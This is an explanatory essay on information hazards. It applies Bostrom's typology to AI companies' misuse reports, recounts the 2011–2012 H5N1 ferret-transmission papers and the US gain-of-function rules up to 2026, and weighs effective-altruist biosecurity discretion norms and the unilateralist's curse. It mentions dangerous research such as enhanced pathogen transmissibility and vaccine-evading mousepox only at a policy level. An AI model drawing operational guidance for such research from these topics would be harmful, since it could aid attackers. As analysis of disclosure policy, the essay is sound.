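# Information hazards, biosecurity precedents and the publication of AI misuse details

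## How true information can do harm: Bostrom's typology

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term this way in 2011, and people now use it in arguments about what to publish on dangerous subjects, from the genetics of viruses to flaws in software. The same arguments come up in artificial intelligence (AI) when someone, usually at an AI company, finds that people have used a chatbot or an AI agent to do harm and has to decide how much to publish about it.

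A misuse report is the public account that results from this decision. It usually describes who the culprits were, what they did with the AI, how much it helped them and how the company stopped them. Some companies also print samples of the culprits' instructions to the AI (prompts), or a list of indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as a domain name or a file signature, that help defenders recognise an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases in seven areas of harm, and the company, which makes the Claude models, hopes that other developers, governments and civil society will use it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) is much shorter and covers a single fraud ring. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave its indicators to industry partners and the authorities instead of printing them. Journalists also read these reports.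 In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic had included snippets of malicious code and prompts. Some criminals presumably read the reports too, which is why publishing such details can do harm.

### The definition and the types that bear on misuse

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) covers information that might yet spread as well as information that already has, so even an unpublished finding can be a hazard. He considers only true information. Lies and mistakes also do harm, but mostly in obvious ways. He also excludes harm that somebody is right to inflict. A true tip that leads the police to a burglar is a hazard from the burglar's point of view, but Bostrom does not count it as one. This exclusion matters here because investigators publish some of their material in order to hurt criminals.

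The definition requires only a risk of harm. Convergence Analysis' explainer *What are information hazards* points out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. The explainer prefers the term "potential information hazard" when nobody can name a specific way harm might come about, and advises against applying the label to a whole field such as biology. Many information hazards are also trivial, such as giving away the end of a film.

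Bostrom classifies information hazards by mode of transfer (the form in which the information is passed on) and by effect (the kind of damage that follows). He deliberately lets the two schemes overlap, so a stolen blueprint is a data hazard by its form and an enemy hazard by its effect.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, from which a developer with the right training can work out the rest. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to prompt others to try it, because they no longer have to fear wasting their time. Any misuse report does this, because readers learn from it that somebody tried something with an AI system and, often, that it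 worked.

An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already public. A template hazard arises when people copy a pattern that nobody has spelled out as a set of facts. For example, firms imitate how a rival organises its work, and individuals pick up a bad role model's habits without noticing. A detailed account of how a gang divides work between people and AI agents could serve as a template, even after an editor has removed every prompt.

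A signaling hazard arises from what a message reveals about its sender. Bostrom's example is a subject that attracts cranks. Serious scholars avoid it for fear of looking like cranks themselves, so it goes unstudied. Misuse reports carry a similar risk for the companies that write them. Publishing a case shows that a company looks for misuse, but also that its product was useful to criminals. If the public dwells on the product's usefulness to criminals, companies have a reason not to publish.

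In an enemy hazard, one of the types Bostrom sorts by effect, an adversary obtains information that makes it stronger and therefore more of a threat. Bostrom stresses that the defender often produces this information. A country that develops a new weapon also creates plans that spies can steal, and it may later have to fight an enemy that has the same weapon. An AI company that explains how it caught a group of fraudsters runs the same risk on a smaller scale, because the fraudsters learn what to change.

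Norm hazard arises when true information weakens a social norm that holds only while people expect one another to keep it. Honest people do well where corruption is rare but lose out where it is common, so accurate news of widespread corruption can make more people corrupt. Similarly, a true report that most job applicants let a chatbot write their references might persuade the rest to do the same. Bostrom also includes the damage that exceptions do to a rule, a point he returns to at the end of his paper.

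The first of Bostrom's remaining types is evocation hazard, in which a vivid presentation causes harm. He also lists the competitiveness, intellectual property, commitment and knowing-too-much hazards, and the information asymmetry, unveiling and recognition hazards. Several types work through human error: the ideological, distraction and temptation, role model, biasing, de-biasing, neuropsychological and information-burying hazards. Others spoil a valued state of mind: the psychological reaction, disappointment, spoiler, mindset, belief-constituted value and embarrassment hazards. The last two are the information system and development hazards.

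### Why "already public" does not settle the matter

Bostrom's account of attention hazard responds to the most common defence of printing a dangerous detail, which is that anyone could have found it anyway. It starts with the adversary, who has countless ways to do harm, most of them impractical. He has limited time and money and does not know in advance which ways are worth trying, so he has to search for them.

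Defenders also try to work out which attacks would work best, and they are often better at it because they have more training and more colleagues. When they publish what worries them most, an adversary can skip the ninety-odd poor options and go straight to the few good ones. Better defensive analysis therefore makes the published list more useful to an adversary.

A toy calculation illustrates how large the effect can be. Suppose a criminal has heard of a hundred schemes, only one of which would work for him, and tries them in random order. He needs about fifty attempts on average. If a respected security team names the five schemes that worry it most, and the one that works is among them, the average falls to three. The team has told him nothing new about how to carry out any of the five, but it has given him a ranking, which may be missing from the public record even when every scheme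 in it has been public for years.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites two historical cases that support the claim that a defender's worry can direct an enemy's interest. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocol, Japan concluded that those powers thought such weapons useful and began its own programme, which it put to use in the Second World War. Decades later, al-Qaeda took up bioterrorism after the United States had expressed concern about it. But Lewis and colleagues picked these two cases because they illustrate the point, and nobody has counted the times officials worried publicly and no enemy responded. In both cases, the signal also came from governments and concerned a whole class of weapon. A technical detail deep in a company's report may attract much less notice.

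The ranking's usefulness also depends on who is searching. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the likely adversaries are few and highly skilled, defenders can share easily discovered information widely, since those adversaries already have it or soon will. If the adversaries are many and unskilled, most of them may never make even an easy discovery on their own. The fact that information is already public is therefore a fairly good reason for sharing it when the concern is a foreign intelligence service, but a weak one when the concern is amateurs.

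### Bostrom's own counterweights

People who invoke information hazards tend to cite the opening pages of Bostrom's paper, but elsewhere in it he gives several reasons not to suppress information. The first follows from the attention argument. An adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom considers rather dull but which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues, whose cases include the 2011–2012 dispute over two bird flu papers, add that a loud public quarrel about whether someone should have released a finding draws attention to the finding and reveals to bad actors which approaches the experts fear.

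Bostrom's second counterweight is that the best response to an information hazard is, in many cases, to ignore it. The benefits of information may be so large that people invest too little in gathering and spreading it, even after allowing for the hazards. Ignorance also has its own dangers, which are often greater. Where some response is necessary, there are alternatives to secrecy, such as putting less effort into discovering certain things or presenting them in a safer format.

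Third, partial information can be worse than full information, in which case the remedy is to publish more. Bostrom says this of certain ideological hazards and of markets in which one side knows more than the other. A case in Lewis and colleagues suggests that it also holds in science. In 2013 researchers described what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin. With their journal's agreement, they left out its genetic sequence because no antitoxin for it yet existed. This also limited the number of groups that could work on an antitoxin and made it harder to find out how large the danger was. When other laboratories did receive strains of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original findings on how different the toxin was and how well the existing antitoxins worked.

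As a last counterweight, Bostrom observes that policies of restriction have often served special interests, and he quotes the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) on secrecy in military technology. Kantrowitz argued that in a culture of secrecy, access to deeper secrets brings status and is many insiders' main source of power, so they unsurprisingly regard publication as a threat to national security. Secrecy also protects what he called cherished errors, mistakes whose correction would embarrass somebody powerful. A critic can attack such a mistake in a journal when the science is open, but inside a secret project the dispute becomes political and the stronger party wins.

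Kantrowitz admitted that researchers like himself start with a bias towards openness, but he accepted secrecy in wartime and thought it right to conceal the positions of submarines. On missile defence, he wanted to keep the designs of decoy warheads secret but make the basic research on telling decoys from real warheads open. This is close to Bostrom's distinction between data and ideas.

Kantrowitz's evidence is thin, though. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness*, a sympathetic review on a forum for effective altruists, notes that he offers few examples and fewer sources, and that private companies routinely develop products in secret without collapsing. One commenter doubted that secrecy makes institutions steadily worse, since agencies and contractors that have worked in secret for decades show no obvious decline. For misuse reports, a milder version of Kantrowitz's claim is enough. The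 company that decides which details are too dangerous to publish is also the company whose product failed, so it can withhold embarrassing details by calling them hazardous.

### An invented case: invoice fraud

Suppose an AI company discovers a gang using its chatbot to write false invoices. The invoices imitate those of real suppliers and ask those suppliers' customers to pay into a new bank account. The four parts of the company's draft report can be classified as follows.

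| Part of the report | Type of hazard | Use to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| The fact of the misuse | Attention; signaling, for the company | Warns firms that good spelling no longer marks a genuine invoice |
| The method in outline | Idea; template | Shows accounts staff where to add a check, such as a call to the supplier |
| The exact prompts | Data; enemy | Helps other AI companies to spot similar requests; does little for accounts staff |
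| The criminals' domains | Enemy, since the gang learns that someone has found it | Lets firms block the messages and search old mail for earlier ones |

The prompts and the domains are the two most specific items in the draft, but the prompts are riskier to publish. A second gang could copy them, whereas it would gain almost nothing from a list of domains that every mail filter is about to block. Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*, describe how defenders routinely use such lists to identify, trace and block malicious activity. Publishing the domains would hurt the original gang, but Bostrom does not count this sort of rightful harm as a hazard. The only reason to delay publishing them is that the gang will buy new ones as soon as it sees the list. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by sharing indicators privately with partners,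 though this leaves out small firms that have no such partnership.

The prompts are technically a data hazard, but a tiny one, because any fluent writer could make up similar ones in ten minutes. If they had bypassed one of the chatbot's safeguards, they would still be a data hazard, but a far more dangerous one. The company can use the typology to identify what kind of harm to look for in each part, but not to measure that harm.

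### What Bostrom leaves undecided

Bostrom says in his introduction that he will catalogue the ways information can do harm, but will not try to establish how common or serious those harms are or how they compare with the benefits of information. He adds that anyone who wants to draw policy conclusions would have to address those questions first, and near the end he says the policy implications are outside the paper's scope.

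Bostrom closes with two opposed responses. The first is to take the hazards seriously, stop assuming that all knowledge should be promoted, and decide field by field what to encourage, what to leave alone and perhaps what to impede. Outsiders should have a say in this, because scholars are biased in favour of their own subjects. The second is to accept that true information sometimes does harm but stay committed to free inquiry, because of what it has achieved and because attempts to steer it are dangerous. Bostrom finds it hard to tell which is better. Although people usually borrow his vocabulary to argue for withholding information, he remarks that perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising policy of openness is itself an information hazard. He means norm hazard, since habits of truthful reporting are fragile and each convenient exception weakens them.

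Citing Bostrom against publishing a detail therefore identifies a way the detail might do harm, but does not show that anyone should withhold it. That requires evidence about who could act on this particular detail who could not act before, and what defenders would lose without it. For the invoice prompts, the evidence would need to show whether fraudsters who have read them write more convincing invoices than those who had to invent their own prompts.

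## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012 and the rules that followed

In the autumn of 2011, *Science* and *Nature* were each considering a paper on how a deadly bird flu virus might come to spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had written the *Science* paper, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had written the *Nature* paper. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, whether the journals should publish them. The board unanimously advised against publishing the details, then changed its mind about three months later. It explained its reasoning both times, so the arguments for withholding and for publishing are unusually easy to compare.

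### What the two teams found

The virus, H5N1, rarely infects people and does not pass easily between them, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), nobody knew before these experiments whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. Both teams altered the virus in the laboratory and tested it on ferrets, whose influenza resembles the human disease in some respects. Each team produced a version that ferrets could catch from one another through the air. This suggested that the virus could change in the same way in nature, though neither study could estimate how likely that was.

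Scientists call such work gain-of-function research, meaning that it gives an organism a new or enhanced property. The controversial cases involve making a pathogen more harmful, easier to transmit or able to infect new hosts. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* explains that researchers do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines and other countermeasures. Dual-use research of concern is a separate category that covers life-science research someone could readily misapply to do serious harm. The ferret studies belonged to both categories.

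The two viruses seem to have differed in lethality, and much of the later argument was about this difference. Kawaoka's team had worked with less virulent strains, but experts disagreed about how lethal Fouchier's virus was. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) includes a January 2012 article in which members of the board wrote that in one case a virus had become transmissible and remained highly pathogenic. By the end of March, most of them no longer thought that either manuscript described such a virus. The experiments could not settle the question because both teams had set out to show that transmission was possible, not to measure how severe the disease was or how readily it spread.

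### The advice to redact

On 20 December 2011, NIH announced the board's first recommendation, which was that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed and passed the advice on to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it. Officials said they were working on a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them.

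In their January article, the board's members gave two main reasons: the details could help a person, an organisation or a government make a similar virus, and the result could be a pandemic deadlier than the influenza of 1918. They admitted that the risk was hard to assess, since it depended on the intentions and abilities of unknown attackers and on how well prepared the public was, but the size of the possible harm persuaded them. They also believed that publishing the result without the details would preserve most of the benefit, because governments would learn that such a virus might arise naturally and could start preparing for it. In Bostrom's terms, they wanted to hold back the data hazard and accept the idea hazard.

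The members called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. They compared the situation to the Asilomar conference of 1975, for which biologists had paused their work on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules. Influenza researchers had just begun a similar pause. On 20 January, the two teams and other scientists announced a voluntary 60-day halt to research that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and to any experiments with H5N1 viruses that were already more transmissible. The journals also voluntarily delayed publication. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the halt ended only in January 2013, the month before the US government issued new rules.

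### Who would receive the missing details

The World Health Organization (WHO) worried instead about the supply of virus samples. Countries where H5N1 circulates send samples to foreign laboratories, and in 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, WHO's members had agreed that these countries should share in the benefits of the research. Both teams had received their samples through WHO's network. If American officials decided who could read the results, the countries that had supplied the virus might reasonably ask why they should keep supplying it.

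WHO brought 22 participants to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, including people directly involved in the work and representatives of countries with H5N1. Under tight security, they read both the full and the redacted manuscripts, then tried to work out how the redacted version would function in practice. Somebody would have to decide which laboratories had a good enough reason to see the removed details, send those details securely and make sure they stayed confidential. No organisation had a system for this. The recipients would be in many countries with different laws, and the participants doubted that anyone could build such a system quickly or keep the information secret once so many people had it.

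Some participants added that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the removed details, since the methods were already in wide use. But if a competent virologist could fill in the gaps, so could many of the surveillance laboratories that supposedly needed the full text, and redaction would have done less harm than those at the meeting feared. Lewis and colleagues distinguish between skilled and unskilled adversaries, and redaction might have stopped only the unskilled ones, who were the least likely to succeed in making a virus even with the full details.

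The practical objection was harder to answer, and the participants agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers. They preferred full disclosure on public health grounds, but only after a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of laboratory safety. They thought that other findings might one day require controlled access.

This conclusion changed the board's choice. In December its members had assumed that health officials would receive the details even if the public did not. With no way to share the details with those officials, redaction meant withholding them from nearly everyone.

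### The second vote

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both manuscripts. It questioned the authors, consulted influenza experts, journal editors and security specialists, and received a classified briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. On Fouchier's paper, the members voted 12 to 6 for communicating the data, methods and conclusions, provided the authors first made some scientific clarifications.

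In a public statement, NSABB (2012) attributed the change to new information about both the risks and the benefits. The revised manuscripts did not seem to contain anything that would allow immediate misuse, and the majority had concluded that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air between ferrets. The members had also seen new evidence, some of it unpublished, about how the virus was evolving in the wild. This evidence strengthened the case that knowing specific mutations could help laboratories recognise dangerous strains in birds and mammals, and help governments decide which vaccines to stockpile. The majority admitted that these ideas needed more research. They also feared that other countries would see redaction as the United States keeping useful health information to itself.

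The board also seems to have weighed the risk differently. In its full findings, NSABB supported unrestricted communication except for information that someone could directly misuse to create a significant risk in the near term, or information whose misuse could be so terrible that no benefit would justify the risk. In January the members had reasoned mostly from the scale of a possible catastrophe, which is close to the second exception. The majority's case in March rested mainly on the first, and the board left the second out of its short statement. A pandemic would have been just as catastrophic in March, but the majority had become less convinced that these papers would help anyone start one soon.

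Replication played a smaller part in the dispute. Scientists publish their methods so that others can repeat and check the work. The board's members had acknowledged this in January before deciding that this case was too dangerous. The botulinum toxin paper of 2013 better illustrates how redaction can hinder such checks, since other laboratories contradicted some of its findings once they obtained the bacterium.

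The six dissenters had joined the unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper, but they thought that Fouchier's manuscript would enable misuse in the near term, because the modified viruses appeared to be about as pathogenic as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits. Wild viruses might not evolve along the same path as laboratory viruses, so surveillance teams that concentrated on the published mutations could miss more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too poor to detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread. The dissenters accepted that global cooperation mattered and that the data might eventually be useful, but thought the full benefit was unlikely to come soon.

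The minority's argument about surveillance holds up well because it does not depend on how lethal the virus was. A list of warning signs is little use to a country that sequences few viruses and receives the results too late. The majority could reply that better surveillance has to start somewhere, and that laboratories cannot look for mutations they have not been told about. The majority based its case for openness partly on evidence that the public was not allowed to see. The security briefing was classified, so outsiders cannot easily judge between the two sides on the risk of misuse, and they could not check the new field data at the time.

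Even the majority recommended that Fouchier's paper leave out any additional information that would let someone build a virus both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air between mammals.

### Publication and its unmeasured effects

On 19 April the US government accepted both recommendations. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, told the journals that he and the health secretary supported full communication, but noted that Fouchier's work was also subject to Dutch law. The Dutch government held that sending the manuscript to an American journal required an export licence, under rules meant to stop the spread of weapons technology. It was therefore claiming a legal power to stop Fouchier's paper from leaving the country, while the American board, whose votes got most of the attention, could only give advice. Fouchier disagreed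 but applied for the licence, and received it in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Nobody appears to have measured how much good or harm the two papers did. No one has publicly linked an attack or an outbreak to either of them, but this is weak evidence that publication was safe. Very few people want to cause a pandemic and fewer still have the skill, so a decade without such an event was likely whether or not the papers made an attack easier. The benefits are also hard to establish, because somebody would have to show that a laboratory recognised a dangerous strain earlier because of the papers and that officials then acted differently as a result. Both predictions from 2012, that the details would improve surveillance and that they would help an attacker, remain largely untested.

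### From the manuscript to the grant

The board's majority and minority agreed that people should start thinking about dual use before a manuscript is finished. By the time it is finished, the virus exists, a number of people know how to make it, and the scientists have spent years on work they expect to publish. The board wanted reviewers to identify such problems early in the research, and asked for an analysis of risks and benefits before anyone did experiments that change how an animal virus spreads or which hosts it can infect.

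The government had already begun to move in this direction with a policy issued in March 2012, as the board was meeting for the second time. The policy required federal agencies to review the research they funded on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, and to reduce the risks where appropriate. A 2014 policy required universities and other research institutions to review such work as well. In October of that year the government also paused funding for some gain-of-function studies on influenza and the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after issuing guidance on how agencies should review proposals to enhance potential pandemic pathogens before funding them.

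In May 2024 the White House replaced these rules with a single policy that covered more experiments. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report posted by UNMC, attributes the change to the COVID-19 pandemic and to concern about American-funded research on bat viruses in Wuhan. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long criticised the government's approach as too lax, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times* that the new policy deserved an A minus. He found it much clearer than the old guidance, but was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky work. Moving the decision from journals to funding agencies had made it easier to stop an experiment in time, but outsiders were less able to learn why officials had allowed one.

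President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy the day before it was due to take effect. Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was in place. It also directed the White House science office to devise a strategy for research that receives no federal funding. Earlier policies had not covered such research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, but other experts feared that its vague wording would also stop useful, low-risk studies.

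### The funding ban of 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Federal agencies may no longer fund research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful. The outcomes include making a biological agent easier to transmit and changing which hosts it can infect. The ban would almost certainly cover the ferret experiments if someone proposed them today.

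If researchers think a project might produce one of the seven outcomes, they must submit a full assessment of its risks and benefits and a plan for avoiding the forbidden outcome. A single independent body then advises the agency on whether to fund the project. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work falls under the rules, and those who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Earlier policies relied on lists of pathogens, but this one applies to any biological agent. It does not cover purely computational research unless the work involves certain foreign countries or institutions.

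By contrast, the policy is mostly advisory about publication. Journals "should consider" setting up procedures for such manuscripts, and editors could review them more strictly than others. An agency can still influence publication through the terms of a grant, for example by requiring scientists to alert a journal before they submit a paper. Research institutions must also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. The policy lists an information hazard (Bostrom's term) among the harms that can make an experiment too dangerous to fund, so such a hazard can now be a reason not to do the research as well as a reason not to publish it.

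Participants at the Geneva meeting could not work out how to distribute an experiment's secret details. This approach avoids that problem because the experiment never takes place. But it also prevents anyone from learning the experiment's main conclusion, which a redacted paper would still include. If a laboratory without American funding produces a manuscript like Fouchier's, its editor will face much the same decision as in 2011, with little more than advice to rely on.

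How strict the ban will be in practice is still unclear. The government gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to set up the independent body and until 17 November to issue guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. In September 2026, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed all potentially dangerous gain-of-function projects as paused until the agency had set its own requirements. Lipsitch thought the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to a *Science* report excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect and treat disease. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese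 account of the dispute, reports that the suspensions that began in 2025 cover 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

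## Norms of discretion in effective-altruist biosecurity and the case against them

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Those who work on biosecurity concentrate on pandemics that could kill a large part of humanity. Government rules on dangerous research mostly apply to laboratories and their funders, but this community's norms also cover conversation. Members discourage one another from speculating about how somebody might cause such a pandemic, even in a reading group.

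Effective altruists in biosecurity treat silence as the default on hazardous subjects mainly because of the scale of the possible harm. If an idea has even a small chance of contributing to a catastrophe, containing it seems worth the loss of a few interesting discussions. They also worry that their own well-meaning discussion groups could end up doing most of the world's brainstorming about the most extreme scenarios, since most people in biosecurity do not focus on them, as Bakerlee and Alexanian point out in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*.

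### The norms as written

Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote their guidance for newcomers, and the May 2024 version is for participants in an introductory course on pandemics. They ask participants not to brainstorm new ways of causing harm, to use well-known historical examples instead, and to concentrate on defences that work against many threats, such as better protective equipment. They also ask them to consult more experienced people before doing anything public, such as publishing a blog post. If a discussion drifts towards dangerous detail, anyone may interrupt it, though they should preferably do so kindly.

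To keep beginners from fearing every topic, the guidance lists some that seem safe. These include one of the two bird flu papers and the fact that some companies that make DNA to order do not screen orders adequately, although a list of those companies would be a hazard. Participants can also discuss an imaginary virus with a 99% fatality rate, provided they do not speculate about its biology.

Bakerlee and Alexanian support this caution with a calculation. They consider a weapon design that accounts for 5% of all catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years and that will become widely known in ten years regardless. Publishing it today would expose the world to it for 30 years instead of 20, raising the risk from that design by half. They conclude that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. That overstates the result, because the 5% was a share of the total risk, not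 a probability. If the total risk were 10%, it would rise to 10.25%. This is still a large effect for one disclosure, but they also assume that nobody would use the extra ten years to prepare a defence.

Lewis and colleagues address researchers and institutions, and their advice is less restrictive. They recommend predicting hazards before the work starts, asking how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in whatever way disadvantages the bad actors most. A finding is more dangerous if it solves the hardest problem an attacker still faces, or if it can substitute for something the attacker lacks, such as money. They compare the botulinum toxin paper with a 2001 experiment in which Australian researchers, working on a way to control mice, made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated animals. The toxin might have become a weapon of terror, but the mousepox result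 raised the possibility of a smallpox virus that could evade the vaccine, so they think publishing that result needed a stronger justification.

In a post for effective altruists, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish draw Bostrom's distinction between ideas and data, and add one between malicious and careless people. They warn that safe information can become dangerous later. When scientists put the smallpox genome online, nobody could build a virus from a printed sequence, but DNA synthesis has since become cheap.

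Half of their post, however, is about the risks of secrecy. In 1972 a graduate student told some fellow students about an experiment her laboratory was considering. Another scientist heard of it and warned her supervisor of dangers the laboratory had not fully thought through. Under a strict norm of silence, she might never have mentioned the plan.

### The unilateralist's curse

The advice to consult others rests on the argument that a harmful finding is more likely to get out when more people decide independently whether to publish it. Suppose ten people know of a finding whose release would do more harm than good, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the finding gets out about 65% of the time. For *n* people who each err with probability *p*, the chance of release is 1 − (1 −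 *p*)^*n*.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave the name "unilateralist's curse" to the way a harmful finding becomes more likely to be released as more people can each decide to release it. In their model, the finding has a true value, which is negative if releasing it would do harm. Each person estimates that value with a random error and publishes if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, each person has about a 16% chance of publishing by mistake, and with four people the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

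The model assumes that everyone wants the common good, that any one person can act alone, and that nobody takes into account that others have reached a different view. The simple formula also works only if people's errors are independent. If all ten people learned the subject from the same teacher and share the same misconceptions, the chance of release falls from 65% towards 10%. Selfish motives, such as wanting fame, would raise it. The formula also assumes that the finding is harmful, which is usually what people are arguing about.

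Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy. People in this position should become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole no longer releases too much. They could share their reasoning, each demand a wider margin of safety before publishing, or let the group decide. If the ten people in the example vote and follow the majority, at least six must err for the finding to be released, which happens about once in 7,000 cases. That figure depends even more heavily on their errors being independent, since a majority that shares one misconception is no more reliable than a single person.

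Consulting the group about whether to share information is awkward, because the consultation itself spreads the information. Bakerlee and Alexanian ask people to get in touch without including the sensitive details. People could also imagine how the group would vote and act on that result, though this works only if they can guess what the others think.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If ten people must all agree to release a useful warning, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, someone will block it about 65% of the time. A community in which anyone can stop a discussion by calling it an information hazard faces a similar risk. Each interruption may do little harm, but a group that reliably gives way to its most nervous member will discuss too few things.

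Unilateral action has done both harm and good. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, who released a few for sport in 1859, to start a plague of them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on a discussion forum, argues that fear of punishment and ordinary conformity already hold people back, so a further principle of conformity would mostly slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall, though they suspect that people remember its successes better than its failures. The reply accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution, but doubts that well-meaning individuals cause much of the danger there.

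### Criticism from within

The unilateralist's curse is a reason to consult other people, but it doesn't establish whom to consult or how to tell whether they are right. Newcomers to effective-altruist biosecurity have to trust senior people's judgement about which threats are serious, because those people will not describe the threats. Suppose campaigners want powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, which would cost about $40 billion at $500 each. Whether that purchase is sensible depends on how likely someone is to release a pathogen against which cheaper masks would fail. If the campaigners cannot discuss that likelihood, they are asking a finance ministry to take it on trust.

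80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* shows that senior people also disagree about discretion. The organisation, which gives careers advice and has close ties to effective altruism, published eleven experts' views on managing information hazards. At least four wanted more openness, while three others put more weight on discretion. The organisation picked the experts itself, so these numbers do not measure opinion in the field.

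One expert struggled even to define the problem when starting out, because nobody would state it. Another complained that a few people had used concerns about information hazards to gain a lot of influence. This expert liked most of them but had seen them make too many mistakes on subjects where outsiders could check their work. A third pointed out that governments withhold some of the sequences they consider dangerous from the people who screen DNA orders. This expert also thought that lurid stories about garage-built superviruses were more likely to inspire an attacker than an honest account of how slow, expensive and frustrating the work would be.

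On the other side, one expert was irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining how to misuse it. Another worried that merely acknowledging a possibility can be the most dangerous disclosure, and preferred to approach selected officials and specialists instead of the public. But the first expert also found it annoying when people could not talk about important issues.

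Bakerlee and Alexanian accept much of the criticism. They agree that caution badly damages a community's ability to reason, and say that experienced colleagues would reasonably dispute some of their advice. Their main defence is that people seldom need the dangerous details. They say they based their own priorities mostly on historical weapons programmes and published experiments, and that many threats call for the same broad defences. They also reject the argument that somebody else will eventually reveal a dangerous idea, because the delay can be long, as with natural selection, which Darwin worked out about twenty years before Wallace.

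The first of these replies is persuasive for a reading group, whose members are not deciding whether to spend $40 billion. It is weaker for a government or a large funder, because someone who doubts that extreme pandemics are likely wants to see the evidence that the norms keep private. Bakerlee and Alexanian allow for disclosure to selected people in such cases. This would satisfy the funder but not the outside critic, who would then have to trust the funder as well.

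Crawford and colleagues had complained in their post that effective altruists shut down too many conversations. Gregory Lewis, the first author of the biotechnology paper, gave a different reply in a comment on the post. He thought the main motive for discretion was often something other than information hazards. Biosecurity is an old field with powerful interests and delicate politics, and inexperienced enthusiasts can alienate the officials whose help they need. One of the anonymous experts likewise thought that people avoid accusing countries of having weapons programmes mostly for diplomatic reasons. These may be good reasons to keep quiet, but they don't depend on what attackers might learn. Citing an information hazard when the real reason is tact makes the decision harder to challenge.

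*Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) makes a similar complaint about AI research, where the feared harm is that a result will speed up the development of more capable systems. It argues that calling an idea hazardous shields it from criticism that might show it to be wrong. It would allow the label only with strong evidence that the idea works on real systems at scale, is not already reasonably well known and advances capabilities more than a typical conference paper. The idea should also have no particular value for safety. Lewis and colleagues instead put the burden of proof on those who favor disclosure, because they think uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution. Their rule makes more sense where one mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible, but applying it to everything that might conceivably be dangerous would leave very little to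 discuss.

### Why computer security is more open

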